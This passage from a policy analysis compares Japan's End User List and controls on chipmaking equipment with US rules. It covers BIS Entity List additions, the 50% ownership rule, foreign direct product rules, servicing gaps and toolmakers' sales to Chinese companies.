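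CISTEC broadly supported the reform because it limited when companies would need a licence. It also thought that naming the products and users of concern would make competition fairer. But it wanted METI to confirm that information from paid company databases did not count as "documents obtained". Otherwise, CISTEC argued, a company that researched its customers thoroughly could incur legal duties that a competitor that did less research would avoid.

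METI replied that exporters should not ignore inconvenient information. In later guidance, it encourages them to use such databases where possible but still doesn't specify whether a match meets the end-user test. Until METI settles this, careful companies may again be at a disadvantage, one of the problems the subcommittee wanted to solve.

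## Which Chinese organisations are on the End User List, and how does it compare with the US Entity List?

METI's End User List reached 835 organisations in October 2025, with about 125 entries under China and 22 under Hong Kong. Most of the Chinese entries are weapons institutes, aerospace companies, universities with military ties or small trading firms. The list overlaps closely with the US Entity List on China's older missile and space institutes, but hardly at all on its chip industry. Huawei, SMIC and the other leading Chinese chip companies are apparently not on METI's list, although BIS put several of them on the Entity List years ago.

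### From 706 names to 835

METI has revised the list three times since the controls on chipmaking equipment began in July 2023. The table starts with the version in force before those revisions.

| In force from | Total | Change | China | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2022 | 670 | +60 | 94 | – |
| 11 December 2023 | 706 | +36 | 101 | 8 |
| 5 February 2025 | 748 | +42 | about 110 | about 16 |
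| 9 October 2025 | 835 | +87 | about 125 | about 22 |

METI's announcements give totals but no breakdown by country. The Chinese and Hong Kong figures for December 2023 come from the numbered entries in METI's list. The 2022 figure of 94 follows from a press report that seven Chinese organisations joined the list in 2023 and that the only removals were in Iran and Hong Kong.

The 2025 figures are estimates based on a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's Commerce Development Promotion Centre (2025), which gives the serial numbers of the Chinese organisations that METI added that October. Under China, the first of these in alphabetical order is number 503 and the last is number 601, a range of 99 entries. The December 2023 list had another 27 Chinese organisations earlier in the alphabet, so the total is 126 if METI has kept them. Subtracting the 15 new entries and adding back two that METI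 removed gives about 113 for February. The same method works for Hong Kong.

Hong Kong's entries have grown fastest proportionally, from eight to about 22 in less than two years. But China and Hong Kong together account for less than a third of METI's 129 net additions between December 2023 and October 2025. The entries listed after Hong Kong's, which in 2023 were for Lebanon and Russia, rose from 62 to about 109. Russia probably accounted for most of that increase.

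Each METI notice on the End User List repeals its predecessor. The January 2025 notice repealed the one from December 2023, so there was no revision in 2024. The September 2025 notice then replaced January's. The October 2025 version appears to be the latest.

Chinese sources reported that the October additions included 21 Chinese companies. METI listed 15 under China and six under Hong Kong, but the Shenzhen bulletin marks two of the 15 as Hong Kong firms too, which leaves 13 on the mainland. Beijing objected the same day, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to stop adding Chinese firms to export control list* (2025).

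### Who is on it, and why

METI gives each organisation one or more types of concern. These were the totals in December 2023, when the categories covered only weapons of mass destruction and missiles:

| Type of concern | China (101 entries) | Hong Kong (8 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 91 | 8 |
| Nuclear weapons | 22 | 2 |
| Chemical weapons | 10 | 1 |
| Biological weapons | 9 | 1 |

METI listed 73 of the Chinese organisations solely over concerns about missiles. Many belong to CASC and CASIC, the two state groups that build China's rockets and missiles. The 73 also include the academy that develops launch vehicles, the Shanghai plant that assembles Chinese airliners, and a drone company, Guangzhou Tianhaixiang Aviation. Weichai Power, which makes diesel engines, and Shaanxi Heavy Duty Automobile, which makes lorries, are presumably listed because mobile missiles need heavy vehicles.

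The best-known addition of December 2023 was the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs and builds China's nuclear warheads. METI's entry gives 16 other names for it, most of them institutes within the academy. *Japan adds Chinese nuclear weapons lab and others to WMD concern list*, a Nikkei story in Sri Lanka's Daily Mirror, says the academy is suspected of using Japanese machine tools. The United States had listed it in 1997.

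Seven universities were on the 2023 list, including Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology and the military's National University of Defense Technology. In October 2025 METI added Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. The list then included all of what analysts call the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven civilian universities with long-standing ties to the arms industry.

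Many of the Chinese entries have little to do with China's own forces. Six of the 2023 entries have names that begin with Dandong, the main Chinese trading city on the North Korean border. LIMMT, a trading company in Dalian, has 14 aliases. Several others make carbon or graphite, which can be used in rocket nozzles. METI doesn't say whom these firms supply, but it is probably concerned that they sell to weapons programmes in Iran, North Korea or elsewhere. Iran had 223 entries in 2023 and North Korea had 153, both far more than China.

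The October 2025 additions are closer to China's modern military electronics. They include:

- the 14th and 28th institutes of the state electronics group CETC, which work on radar and on command systems
- CETC Chip Technology, and Chengdu RML, which makes microwave components
- CASIC's Second Academy, a developer of air-defence missiles
- the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
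- the Nanjing Fiberglass Research and Design Institute

METI had just added conventional weapons to the types of concern, which probably explains some of these names. Until then, an institute known mainly for battlefield radar did not fit the list's categories well. METI said the new information covered organisations whose transactions exporters need to verify, which is slightly softer than the phrase it uses for weapons of mass destruction, "concern cannot be eliminated".

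Exporters have found the list awkward to use. Nikkei reported complaints that METI gave some Chinese and North Korean names only in English. The 2023 list, for example, has no Chinese characters for Beijing Starneto Technology. Many Chinese names that differ in characters look the same in Latin letters, so a Japanese company with a contract written in Chinese may struggle to tell whether its customer is the listed one.

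### The chip companies that are missing

None of these seven companies is on the December 2023 list or among the Chinese additions of October 2025:

- Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment and designs AI chips
- SMIC and Hua Hong, which make chips for other companies
- YMTC and CXMT, which make memory chips
- SMEE, which makes lithography machines
- Naura, which makes etching, deposition and other chip equipment

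The February 2025 additions are harder to check by name because METI's announcement gives only the total. Probably none of the seven was among them, because METI was then still listing organisations only over concerns about weapons of mass destruction and missiles, and the press would almost certainly have reported Huawei's addition.

BIS added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, SMIC in 2020, YMTC and SMEE in December 2022, and Naura in December 2024. It did not add CXMT in that last round, so the contrast between the US and Japanese lists is not complete for every company.

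METI is evidently willing to list a chip company when it sees a link to a weapons programme. In December 2023 its list already included the Russian chipmakers Mikron, Angstrem and Angstrem-T for missiles, and the Russian chip designer Milandr for nuclear weapons. It also included two Chinese organisations, Hebei Sinopack Electronics and the Xi'an Microelectronics Technology Institute, a CASC institute that works on electronics for rockets and spacecraft. METI has left out SMIC and Huawei either because it hasn't seen such a link or because it has chosen not to act on one.

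The October 2025 reform allowed METI to also list organisations for supplying parts for conventional weapons. METI used this new ground to list CETC Chip Technology, which belongs to a defence electronics group, but none of the large commercial chipmakers.

The omission matters mainly for sales of goods that are not on the control list. According to the Shenzhen bulletin, an October 2025 report by a US House of Representatives committee listed SMIC and YMTC among the main customers of five large toolmakers, including Japan's Tokyo Electron.

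### What BIS added in 2024 and 2025

BIS can list an organisation without showing a link to a weapon. In December 2022, its rule *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* added several companies belonging to the AI chip designer Cambricon for acquiring or trying to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation. BIS described them as major developers, makers and sellers of AI chips with close ties to organisations that support the Chinese military.

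The batch of 2 December 2024, which came with the equipment rule described earlier, covered much more of the chip industry. It listed 140 organisations, most of them Chinese. A table by Rhodium Group, a US research firm, names many of them, including Nanda Optoelectronic's chipmaking materials companies, the inspection equipment maker Jingce Semiconductor, the design software company Huada Jiutian (Empyrean in English) and an investment firm, JAC Capital. BIS was therefore listing the suppliers and financiers of Chinese chip plants as well as the plants. None of these names is on Japan's 2023 list or among the Chinese organisations Japan added in October 2025.

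In January 2025 BIS added a group of optics and electronics organisations to the Entity List, including Chengdu RML, the Changchun optics institute and Peng Cheng Laboratory (Federal Register, *Revisions to the Entity List*, 2025). The same rule added a company in Myanmar that, according to the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, had provided the military government with surveillance services and money. Japan's list has no category for such conduct.

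BIS added 32 organisations to the Entity List on 12 September 2025, 23 of them in China. It listed two of the Chinese companies because, it said, they had bought American chipmaking equipment for SMIC. Japan's End User List apparently doesn't include even SMIC itself, which illustrates the two lists' different purposes.

Another batch of Entity List additions, covering 26 organisations and three addresses, mostly in China and Turkey, took effect on 8 October 2025, one day before Japan's revised list. According to the Shenzhen bulletin, BIS linked many of the Chinese entries to American electronic parts found in the wreckage of drones flown by Iran-backed groups. METI lists only organisations, whereas BIS also lists addresses. The three in this batch are in Hong Kong, and any company that uses one of them needs a licence to receive items under US jurisdiction, which makes it harder for a trading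 firm to escape the controls by changing its name.

### How much do the lists overlap?

In December 2023 Nikkei counted about 600 China-related entries on the US list and 101 on Japan's. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because, as Nikkei warned, the two governments count differently. METI's single entry for CAEP covers the academy and 16 other names, whereas BIS sometimes lists a parent and its institutes separately.

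It is more informative to take batches of US names and look for them in METI's 2023 list and its October 2025 additions:

| US batch | Chinese names checked | Found in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes in a 2016 US rule | 12 | 12 |
| January 2025 | 9 | 2 |
| 8 October 2025 | 16 | 0 |

The first batch comes from a rule on govinfo, the US government's publications site. BIS tightened the terms for twelve Chinese organisations it had already listed, requiring licences even for the least sensitive American goods. They include a nuclear fuel plant in Baotou, Northwestern Polytechnical University and several missile and space institutes. All twelve were on Japan's list in December 2023, although exporters have to check the aliases to find some of them. For instance, "33 Institute" is the Beijing Automation Control Equipment Institute.

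The two matches from January 2025 are Chengdu RML and the Changchun institute, which METI added nine months after BIS did. This check excludes METI's February 2025 additions, so the true figure for the January batch could be slightly higher. The zero for October 2025 is less informative because the US and Japanese revisions took effect a day apart and METI had already announced its own.

At least five of the 21 organisations METI added in October 2025 were already on the US list. BIS listed CASIC's Second Academy and CETC's 14th institute in August 2018. The Federal Register's *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) added CETC Chip Technology and the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences in May 2024. The 2022 rule also listed a company belonging to CETC's 28th institute, while METI added the institute itself.

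METI has probably used the US list as a source for a long time. In 2014 the Chinese entry that CISTEC had most trouble identifying was a missile plant that METI called the "Xiangdong Machinery Factory". METI gave only an English name. CISTEC could not readily find the factory online and concluded that the aliases belonged to three different organisations. The US entry, which CISTEC took to be METI's source, had a similar description. METI would be unlikely to describe such an obscure plant in the same confusing way if it had worked from its own intelligence. The factory no longer appears under that name in the 2023 list.

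METI follows the United States selectively and sometimes very late. It lists organisations with a visible connection to weapons but leaves out most of the recent chip industry additions to the US list. Heigo Sato, an export control expert at Takushoku University, gave Nikkei part of the reason when he said that American officials examine every department of a suspect organisation in detail. He suggested that METI set up a specialised unit to do similar analysis. More staff might shorten the delays, but a shortage of staff wouldn't by itself explain why METI has left out companies as well known as SMIC.

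BIS sets a licensing policy for each organisation on the US Entity List, and it continued to grant licences for exports to SMIC after listing it. Nikkei's statement that the United States in principle embargoes exports to listed organisations is therefore too strong for some entries. Officials from the US departments of Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decide who goes on the list. They can add a name by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one.

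### The American 50% rule

A company on either list can set up a subsidiary under a new name. Before September 2025, BIS treated a legally separate subsidiary as unlisted unless it had its own entry on the Entity List. Branches that were legally part of a listed company were covered, whatever their name.

On 29 September 2025, the day METI announced its own revision, BIS extended the Entity List to any company that listed organisations own by 50% or more. The stakes can be direct or indirect, and BIS adds them together. The Shenzhen bulletin gives an example:

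$$35\% + 15\% = 50\%$$

If one listed company owns 35% of a firm and another owns 15%, the firm is covered even though neither controls it alone. If the two owners face different licensing terms, the stricter terms apply. BIS also counted stakes held by companies on its separate list of military end users and by some companies under US Treasury sanctions. The Treasury had long applied a similar ownership test to its own sanctions.

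A stake below 50% did not trigger the rule, but BIS told exporters to treat a significant minority holding, or shared directors, as a warning sign. An exporter that didn't know the percentage had to find it out or apply for a licence. This requirement is demanding in China, where ownership records can be hard to obtain. BIS issued a 60-day temporary licence for some transactions and let affected companies apply for an exemption.

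The rule applied for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025, after President Trump and President Xi agreed a trade truce. During the suspension, the older test of legal separateness applied again. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, so the rule should now be back in force unless BIS has extended the suspension. Exporters can check the current rule in Part 744 of the US regulations on the eCFR, the government's continuously updated text.

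Japan has no equivalent ownership rule. In its notice for the October 2025 list, METI tells exporters to check whether the user's name appears on the list, but does not mention who owns the user. If CETC's 14th institute, which is now on the list, set up a wholly owned company to buy laboratory instruments, the US rule would cover that company from its first day, while Japan's list would not include it until METI added it as a separate entry or as an alias of the institute.

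The tests for end use and end user would still apply, and METI says that a company's absence from the list does not exempt an exporter from applying for a licence. But if the paperwork describes only civilian work, an exporter does not need a licence just because a listed institute owns the company, whereas the American rule would require one.

The aliases METI lists fill a little of this gap. For example, the entry for one CASC institute includes the company Beijing Aerospace Times Optical-Electronic Technology. But METI has to find each such name itself, and it can update the list only by issuing a new one.

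### Japan's other list of Chinese companies

The press often confuses the End User List with a set of export bans that Japan imposed over the war in Ukraine. Under these bans, a foreign ministry notice names organisations outside Russia and Belarus to which exports are prohibited. The confusion is understandable because the dates are close. The government made the first designations on 15 December 2023, nine days after METI announced that month's revision of the End User List. It last updated the notice on 12 September 2025, shortly before another revision of the list.

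The notice names 56 organisations, of which 31 have addresses in mainland China or Hong Kong. Others are in Turkey, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, India and the United Arab Emirates. Most of the Chinese ones look like small electronics traders, often with an office in a Hong Kong commercial building. Two of them give addresses in the Ho King Commercial Centre in Mong Kok, which also contains two of the three addresses that BIS listed in October 2025. The Chinese entries also include three larger names from the space industry, Chang Guang Satellite, Spacety and HEAD Aerospace.

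The End User List and the Russia notice have quite different legal consequences. An exporter with evidence of a civilian use may not have to apply for a licence to supply a company on the End User List, but such evidence does not lift a ban under the Russia notice. The reasons for naming a company also differ. The notice is part of Japan's measures over Ukraine, and a company can be named in it without making weapons itself.

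Guangzhou Ausay Technology and Hong Kong's Win Key have been on both lists since October 2025. Adding them to the End User List made little practical difference to sales from Japan because the existing ban was stricter. Chang Guang Satellite is named in the Russia notice but is not on METI's 2023 list or among its October 2025 additions.

Baker McKenzie (2025) reports that on 29 September 2025, the day METI published its new End User List, Japan also restored United Nations sanctions against Iran, restricting payments to 78 organisations and 43 people. These financial sanctions are a third set of names, also separate from the End User List. An exporter that screens a customer only against METI's 835 names could therefore miss a ban that applies to the same sale.

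## Where did Japan stop short of the US rules on chipmaking equipment?

Japan lists nearly the same machines as the United States but has not copied the US restrictions that depend on which factory or company gets a machine, or on who does the work. A Japanese toolmaker can therefore repair machines in Chinese plants that make advanced chips, sell those plants equipment that isn't on Japan's control list, and supply ordinary parts to Chinese toolmakers. In December 2024, BIS extended US law to many foreign-made chip tools. This could have closed much of the gap, but BIS exempted exports from Japan. In its 2024 financial year, the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion of equipment to Chinese companies that were already on US lists, more than three large American toolmakers combined.

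### The US rules on foreign-made tools

In December 2024 BIS created two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, one based on the destination and the other on the customer.

The destination rule covers the most sensitive machines, those that need a licence to go from the United States to anywhere in China. The customer rule applies to 16 entries on the Entity List that BIS marked with a "Footnote 5" because it thinks these organisations help or could help China make advanced chips. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts nine new entries and seven older ones. The customer rule covers a much wider range of tools than the destination rule, including those in 3B993 and 3B994, and applies even if the listed organisation is only a middleman in the sale.

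Both rules require some link to American technology, but a slight one is enough. A Japanese etching machine meets this requirement if its maker used certain US technology, if it was made in a plant with important American tools, or if it contains a part from such a plant, even a single chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that every integrated circuit has passed through at least one American tool, because it found these tools to be so common in chip plants. Since nearly all complex chipmaking machines contain chips, the rules would cover most of the relevant equipment that Japan makes.

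A foreign product with only a small share of US parts normally falls outside US controls, but BIS set the permitted share at zero for these tools if they contain an American chip.

The exemption removes most of this for Japan. It covers 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP on toolmakers' sales to China. BIS said it exempted them because their governments belong to the international control regimes and have the legal power to control the key equipment themselves.

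The exemption depends on where a machine is shipped from. For a toolmaker with its headquarters in Japan, the US requirements are roughly these:

| Shipped from | Machines that BIS restricts for all of China | Other chip tools, to a Footnote 5 organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | No US licence | No US licence |
| South Korea | US licence, unless South Korea has an equivalent control | US licence for 3B993 tools only, unless South Korea has an equivalent control |
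| Malaysia | US licence, unless Malaysia has an equivalent control | US licence for 3B993 tools only |

A company in Japan loses the benefit if its ultimate parent is Chinese. A Japanese company can also need a US licence to redirect a 3B993 tool already in China to a Footnote 5 customer. Moving the tool from a warehouse to the plant it was always meant for doesn't count as a transfer.

For a machine that a Japanese company makes in and ships from Japan, the main question is therefore whether METI requires a licence. US law still applies to a smaller part of such a company's business, such as goods it makes in the United States. Japan has no general re-export control, so a tool that a subsidiary builds in Malaysia may be largely outside METI's control, but the US destination rule can cover it. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of a US bill on allied controls,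 says Japan and the Netherlands have implicitly accepted this use of US law against smuggling through other countries.

### Unlisted tools for advanced factories

BIS restricts exports to any Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, even if its owner is not on the Entity List. An American company may be free to sell a machine to a plant making chips for washing machines but need a licence to sell the same machine to a plant making AI processors.

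BIS defines "advanced" differently for each type of chip. For logic chips, which include processors, the threshold is the 16/14-nanometre generation, when manufacturers began to use FinFETs. For NAND flash, the memory used for long-term storage, it is 128 layers. The old threshold for DRAM was based only on the spacing of a chip's features, and manufacturers could fit much more memory on a chip without crossing it. BIS therefore replaced it in December 2024 with limits on the area of a memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre, and has since tightened both.

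Chipmakers often run old and new production lines on one site, so BIS has written warnings for suppliers. If a plant for older chips is physically connected to one for advanced chips, a supplier has to treat both as advanced unless it can show otherwise. If a plant that supposedly makes older chips orders a machine designed for advanced ones, the supplier has to find out why before shipping the machine.

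Japan has no published rule based on how advanced a factory's chips are. Its catch-all controls depend on a link to weapons, and the October 2025 reform left chipmaking machines out of its six product groups. METI also left conventional ion implanters off its list in May 2025. An American company needs a licence to sell one to a Chinese plant that makes 7-nanometre processors, but a Japanese company can ship the same type of machine from Japan without a licence unless it learns of a link to weapons of mass destruction or METI sends it a notice. The US customer rule would not stop the Japanese company even if it shipped the implanter from Malaysia, because Japanese-headquartered companies need a US licence there only for 3B993 tools and the implanter is in 3B994.

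By contrast, Japan put most types of 3B993 machine on its control list for every destination in May 2025. More than four months later, the House committee recommended that BIS control 3B993 and 3B994 for the whole of China. However, Japan's licensing requirement limits sales only if METI refuses some applications.

METI may also be restricting some sales in ways it doesn't publish. The House Select Committee on the CCP says Japan and the Netherlands have limited exports of certain Tokyo Electron and ASML tools to particular users, on top of their controls for all of China. (ASML is the Dutch company that dominates lithography.) The committee doesn't identify the tools or users, and it says no ally has restricted all tools and services to the companies on US lists.

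The US rule also allows some sales. In December 2024, BIS created a licence exception that lets restricted companies whose plants don't make advanced chips keep buying older equipment. Only one organisation was eligible at first. Suppliers must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the plant hasn't switched to advanced chips.

### Repairs and spare parts

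Chipmaking machines need ongoing servicing after a plant buys them. ChinaTalk says toolmakers' engineers work full time inside their customers' plants, calibrating machines, replacing worn parts and doing preventive maintenance. An idle machine is expensive because it can hold up the steps that follow it.

American companies and citizens need a licence to do this work in a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, even if the machine arrived legally years ago. Four of the warning signs that BIS added in December 2024 bear on such requests:

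- The supplier has reason to doubt that someone obtained the right licence for the machine.
- A third party has altered the machine for more advanced work since its export.
- A new customer has the same managers or technical leaders as a company on the Entity List.
- A new customer wants a part or service that the supplier designed for a customer that BIS has since listed.

Japanese law controls the goods and technology that a repair may require, but not the repair itself. A company needs a licence to send a listed part from Japan, and METI's heading for chipmaking machines includes parts and accessories for the listed machines. It may also need a licence if its engineers in Japan send controlled technical data to colleagues in China. If an engineer in China uses unlisted parts and knowledge already there to fix a machine, METI has little to license.

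Analysts disagree about how far Japan restricts servicing in practice. According to ChinaTalk, Japan lets its companies service equipment in Chinese plants even if they could no longer sell that equipment there, and Tokyo Electron still services etching and deposition tools in plants known to make advanced chips. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says Japan and the Netherlands have taken significant and "often discreet" steps to restrict both supplies and servicing for such plants. Both could be partly right, because METI can attach conditions to licences, refuse to license particular parts or warn a company privately without adopting a general ban. But the CSIS paper gives no example of a Japanese restriction on servicing. It also says Japan cannot control items outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, although Japan has done so repeatedly since 2023, which is a reason for some caution about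 its account of Japanese practice.

ChinaTalk doubts some experts' prediction that chipmaking machines in China would stop working within a year if foreign companies withdrew. Tokyo Electron and ASML hire many of their service engineers in China, who could move to the chip plants for higher pay. Parts would be harder to find. The lasers in ASML's scanners, for example, wear out, and one supplier is Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, so a Japanese restriction on such parts could affect Dutch machines too. Chinese plants might turn to a domestic laser maker, Beijing RSLaser, or to unauthorised copies.

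Chinese companies are much further behind in lithography than in etching and deposition, where their tools are already close to what advanced chips require. Tokyo Electron makes etching and deposition tools but not lithography scanners. A Japanese ban on servicing its tools would therefore probably do less damage to Chinese chipmaking than a Dutch ban on servicing ASML's. It could still do considerable damage, since Chinese toolmakers could not quickly replace all of Tokyo Electron's machines.

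### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

Chinese companies can also use foreign parts to build their own chipmaking machines. BIS requires a licence for items on the US control list if the supplier knows the items will help develop or make certain chipmaking equipment in China. In December 2024 it extended this rule to the development and production of tools in 3B993 and 3B994. It also made clear that the rule still applies if a supplier first sends an item to another country for assembly into a larger component that a Chinese company will use to build the tool.

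American and allied toolmakers buy components in China, and BIS did not want to cut them off from those suppliers. It therefore allows exports of less sensitive items to Chinese factories that make parts for companies based in the United States or a partner country. This permission runs until 31 December 2026.

Japan has no similar rule on parts. A Japanese company could normally sell an unlisted valve to the Chinese toolmaker Naura without a licence, because Naura apparently isn't on METI's End User List and building chip tools isn't weapons work. An American supplier would need a licence because Naura is on the US Entity List. If the valve were on Japan's list of controlled goods, the Japanese company would need a licence whoever the customer was. It would also need one to share the technology for designing or making a listed machine, so Japan does restrict the most direct kind of help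 to Chinese toolmakers.

This gap could matter more over time than the sale of finished machines. The House committee says toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, so a Chinese toolmaker without access to foreign parts would have to develop many more itself. From 2020 to 2023, Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% to 14%, and their share of the world market rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

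### Limits on people

Since October 2022 BIS has restricted what "US persons" may do to support the production of advanced chips in China. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies. The rule can apply even if no American product is involved, so an American engineer who takes a job on a Chinese company's 7-nanometre production line may need a licence.

A Japanese citizen does not need a licence under FEFTA to take that job. The engineer could break Japanese law by passing on controlled technology, for example by sending design files from Japan, but operating a machine or organising a maintenance schedule would not normally be an offence. It may be hard to tell where an engineer's general experience ends and controlled technology begins, particularly after the engineer has moved to China.

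### How readily the two governments refuse licences

A licence requirement can amount to a ban or a formality, depending on how officials decide applications. BIS applies a presumption of denial to applications to supply most of the 140 organisations it added to the Entity List in December 2024. METI has not announced a comparable presumption against Chinese chipmakers.

BIS's published policy is sometimes less strict than it sounds, however. When it listed SMIC in 2020, it presumed refusal only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. The House committee obtained data on later applications from two unnamed toolmakers to supply SMIC and its affiliates:

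| Outcome | First toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | Second toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Refused | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without a decision | 32 | 13 |
| Pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

BIS approved 149 of the 262 applications, or 57%, and refused 27. The committee thinks the approved machines were probably not for advanced chips. METI's approval rate for the same customers would be a better basis for comparing the two systems than the wording of their policies. If METI refused most applications for advanced plants, its control on listed machines could be stricter in practice than a US rule with many approvals.

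Japan's exemption also makes US licensing policy more lenient. By default, BIS decides applications involving a Footnote 5 organisation case by case, without presuming refusal, if a foreign-made machine does the same job and doesn't need a US licence under the customer rule. An American company that wants to sell an etching machine can therefore point to a similar one that Tokyo Electron can sell from Japan without that licence, unless BIS has set a stricter policy for the organisation involved.

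### What the toolmakers sold

During its 11-month investigation, the House committee asked five companies for sales data: Tokyo Electron, ASML and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Together they have an estimated 80–85% of the world market. The data cover the financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The committee relied on the companies' own figures and did not look for violations of the law.

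The five companies earned $38 billion in China in 2024, which was 66% more than in 2022 and made up 39% of their worldwide revenue. According to the committee's figures in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025), China accounted for as much as 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024, compared with 36% for both ASML and Applied Materials.

The committee counted a Chinese company as "restricted" if it, or a known parent or affiliate, was on the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits investment or a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies. In 2024 the five toolmakers made these sales to customers that were restricted at the time:

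- ASML: $2.98 billion
- Tokyo Electron: $1.23 billion
- Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together: $786 million

ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to such customers more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while those of the three American companies fell by 56%. (A footnote in the report says the American sales were roughly steady on this definition, so the size of the fall is uncertain.)

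The Chinese chipmaker Pengxinwei (PXW) is probably the clearest case. PXW belongs to a network of plants linked to Huawei and focuses on advanced logic chips. BIS listed it in December 2022. Between 2022 and 2024, it was among the 30 largest Chinese customers of both Tokyo Electron and ASML, but not of any of the American companies. The ranking covers the whole period, so some of these sales may predate the listing.

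Tokyo Electron and Lam compete directly, and their figures show what happened as the US lists grew:

| Share of the company's revenue in China | Tokyo Electron, 2023 | Tokyo Electron, 2024 | Lam, 2023 | Lam, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From customers already restricted at the time of sale | 24.6% | 21.3% | 29% | 7% |
| From all customers that were restricted by February 2025 | 47.2% | 51.3% | 39% | 59% |

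Lam's sales to restricted customers fell by about $900 million, but its sales to companies that the US government restricted later rose by about $2 billion. The committee suspects that Lam moved some of its business from the first group to the second. Tokyo Electron kept selling to both. If Japan had copied the Entity List in 2023, Tokyo Electron might also have found other Chinese customers, so the effect on its total sales could have been small.

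The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of Tokyo Electron's business depended on the difference between the two countries' laws. If $1.23 billion was 21.3% of its revenue in China, the total was:

$$\frac{1.23}{0.213} \approx 5.8 \text{ billion dollars}$$

About $3.0 billion of this came from customers that the US government had restricted by February 2025, including $1.7 billion from companies it had not yet restricted when Tokyo Electron supplied them. American companies could often sell to those companies too. On this measure, a little over a fifth of Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue came from customers on which US policy was clearly stricter.

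The true share could be lower, because some of the companies counted as restricted were only on the investment or military lists, which don't require an export licence. It could be higher, because the 2024 figure probably leaves out the memory maker CXMT. BIS already restricted supplies to CXMT because of the chips it made, but CXMT was not on the Entity List, and the Defense Department added it to the military list only in January 2025.

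Tokyo Electron's financial year ends in March, so its figures for 2024 probably run only to March 2024. By then, Japan's first equipment controls had been in force for about eight months, and METI had not yet made its 2025 additions. The figures are therefore better evidence of what Japan's 2023 rules allowed than of what the current rules allow. They also don't cover other Japanese suppliers, such as Nikon and Canon.

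### How much do the gaps matter?

Much of the equipment may have gone into production of older chips, which neither government set out to stop. The committee's figures for Tokyo Electron don't separate old production lines from advanced ones, and companies such as SMIC have both. China's output of advanced logic chips has also grown only slowly since 2020, according to the committee, which partly credits existing US, Dutch and Japanese controls. But this argument is weaker for memory chips, because the US thresholds cover most memory production in China, and the memory maker YMTC was one of the largest Chinese customers of all five toolmakers.

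The years 2023 and 2024 may also have been unusual. Some toolmakers told the committee that customers elsewhere cut their spending in 2023, which let them ship delayed Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022. The committee believes Chinese companies were also stockpiling. Buyers adapted to the rules as well. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's newer immersion scanners, Chinese orders for two of those models fell to zero, while orders for an older model that most plants could still buy nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

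Sales have since fallen from that peak, at least for ASML. The committee put China's share of ASML's revenue at 36% for 2024, and CSIS puts it at 27% for 2025. In early 2025, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies were also below their 2024 level but above their 2022 level. The committee could not tell whether the drop would last or the purchases were only delayed. Even if Chinese plants now buy fewer machines, they still need parts and repairs for the ones they stockpiled, so lower sales make the servicing gap more important.

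A stricter Japanese rule could also create business for Chinese toolmakers. CSIS argues that every broad restriction speeds up China's efforts to replace foreign equipment, and that countries lose influence over China when it no longer needs their products. The House committee answers that China will try to replace foreign equipment anyway. It thinks narrow controls help Chinese toolmakers most, because the toolmakers can replace one type of machine at a time while their customers keep using foreign machines for everything else, and that a broad ban that included parts would force them to replace everything at once.

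Both views have some evidence behind them. Chinese toolmakers were already gaining market share before Japan's controls began, and in December 2025 China told chip plants to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, according to CSIS. Chinese plants would therefore be replacing some Japanese machines whatever METI did. But a sudden ban would remove Tokyo Electron as a competitor in etching and deposition, where Chinese tools are already fairly good. It would probably reduce China's output for a while and then leave its toolmakers with a larger home market.

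CSIS also warns that restrictions that cut production at CXMT and YMTC could further raise memory prices in other countries. Prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 as companies built AI data centres. Toolmakers might lose less than their Chinese sales suggest. ASML's chief executive said in 2022 that excluding China would not change the company's prospects for 2030 very much, because chipmakers would build the plants elsewhere.

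## How have Washington and Beijing pressed Japan, and what explains its choices?

In 2024 the United States threatened to apply its own law to Japanese chipmaking tools. By 5 December 2026 Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would do so automatically if Japan missed a deadline. China has protested against Japan's controls, and in 2026 it restricted trade with Japan, though it ties those restrictions mainly to Taiwan and Japanese defence policy. Japan's weapons-based export law explains most of the missing controls on factories and repairs, but it doesn't explain why METI left out some goods that it could easily have listed.

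### American threats in 2024

In July 2024, US officials warned allied governments that they were considering a wider foreign direct product rule if companies such as Tokyo Electron and ASML kept shipping to China, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Semiconductors and the US-Japan Standoff* (Hamamoto, 2026). Tokyo Electron's shares fell by almost 7.5%. Japan and the Netherlands objected, and by the end of the month Bloomberg reported that Washington would exempt both countries.

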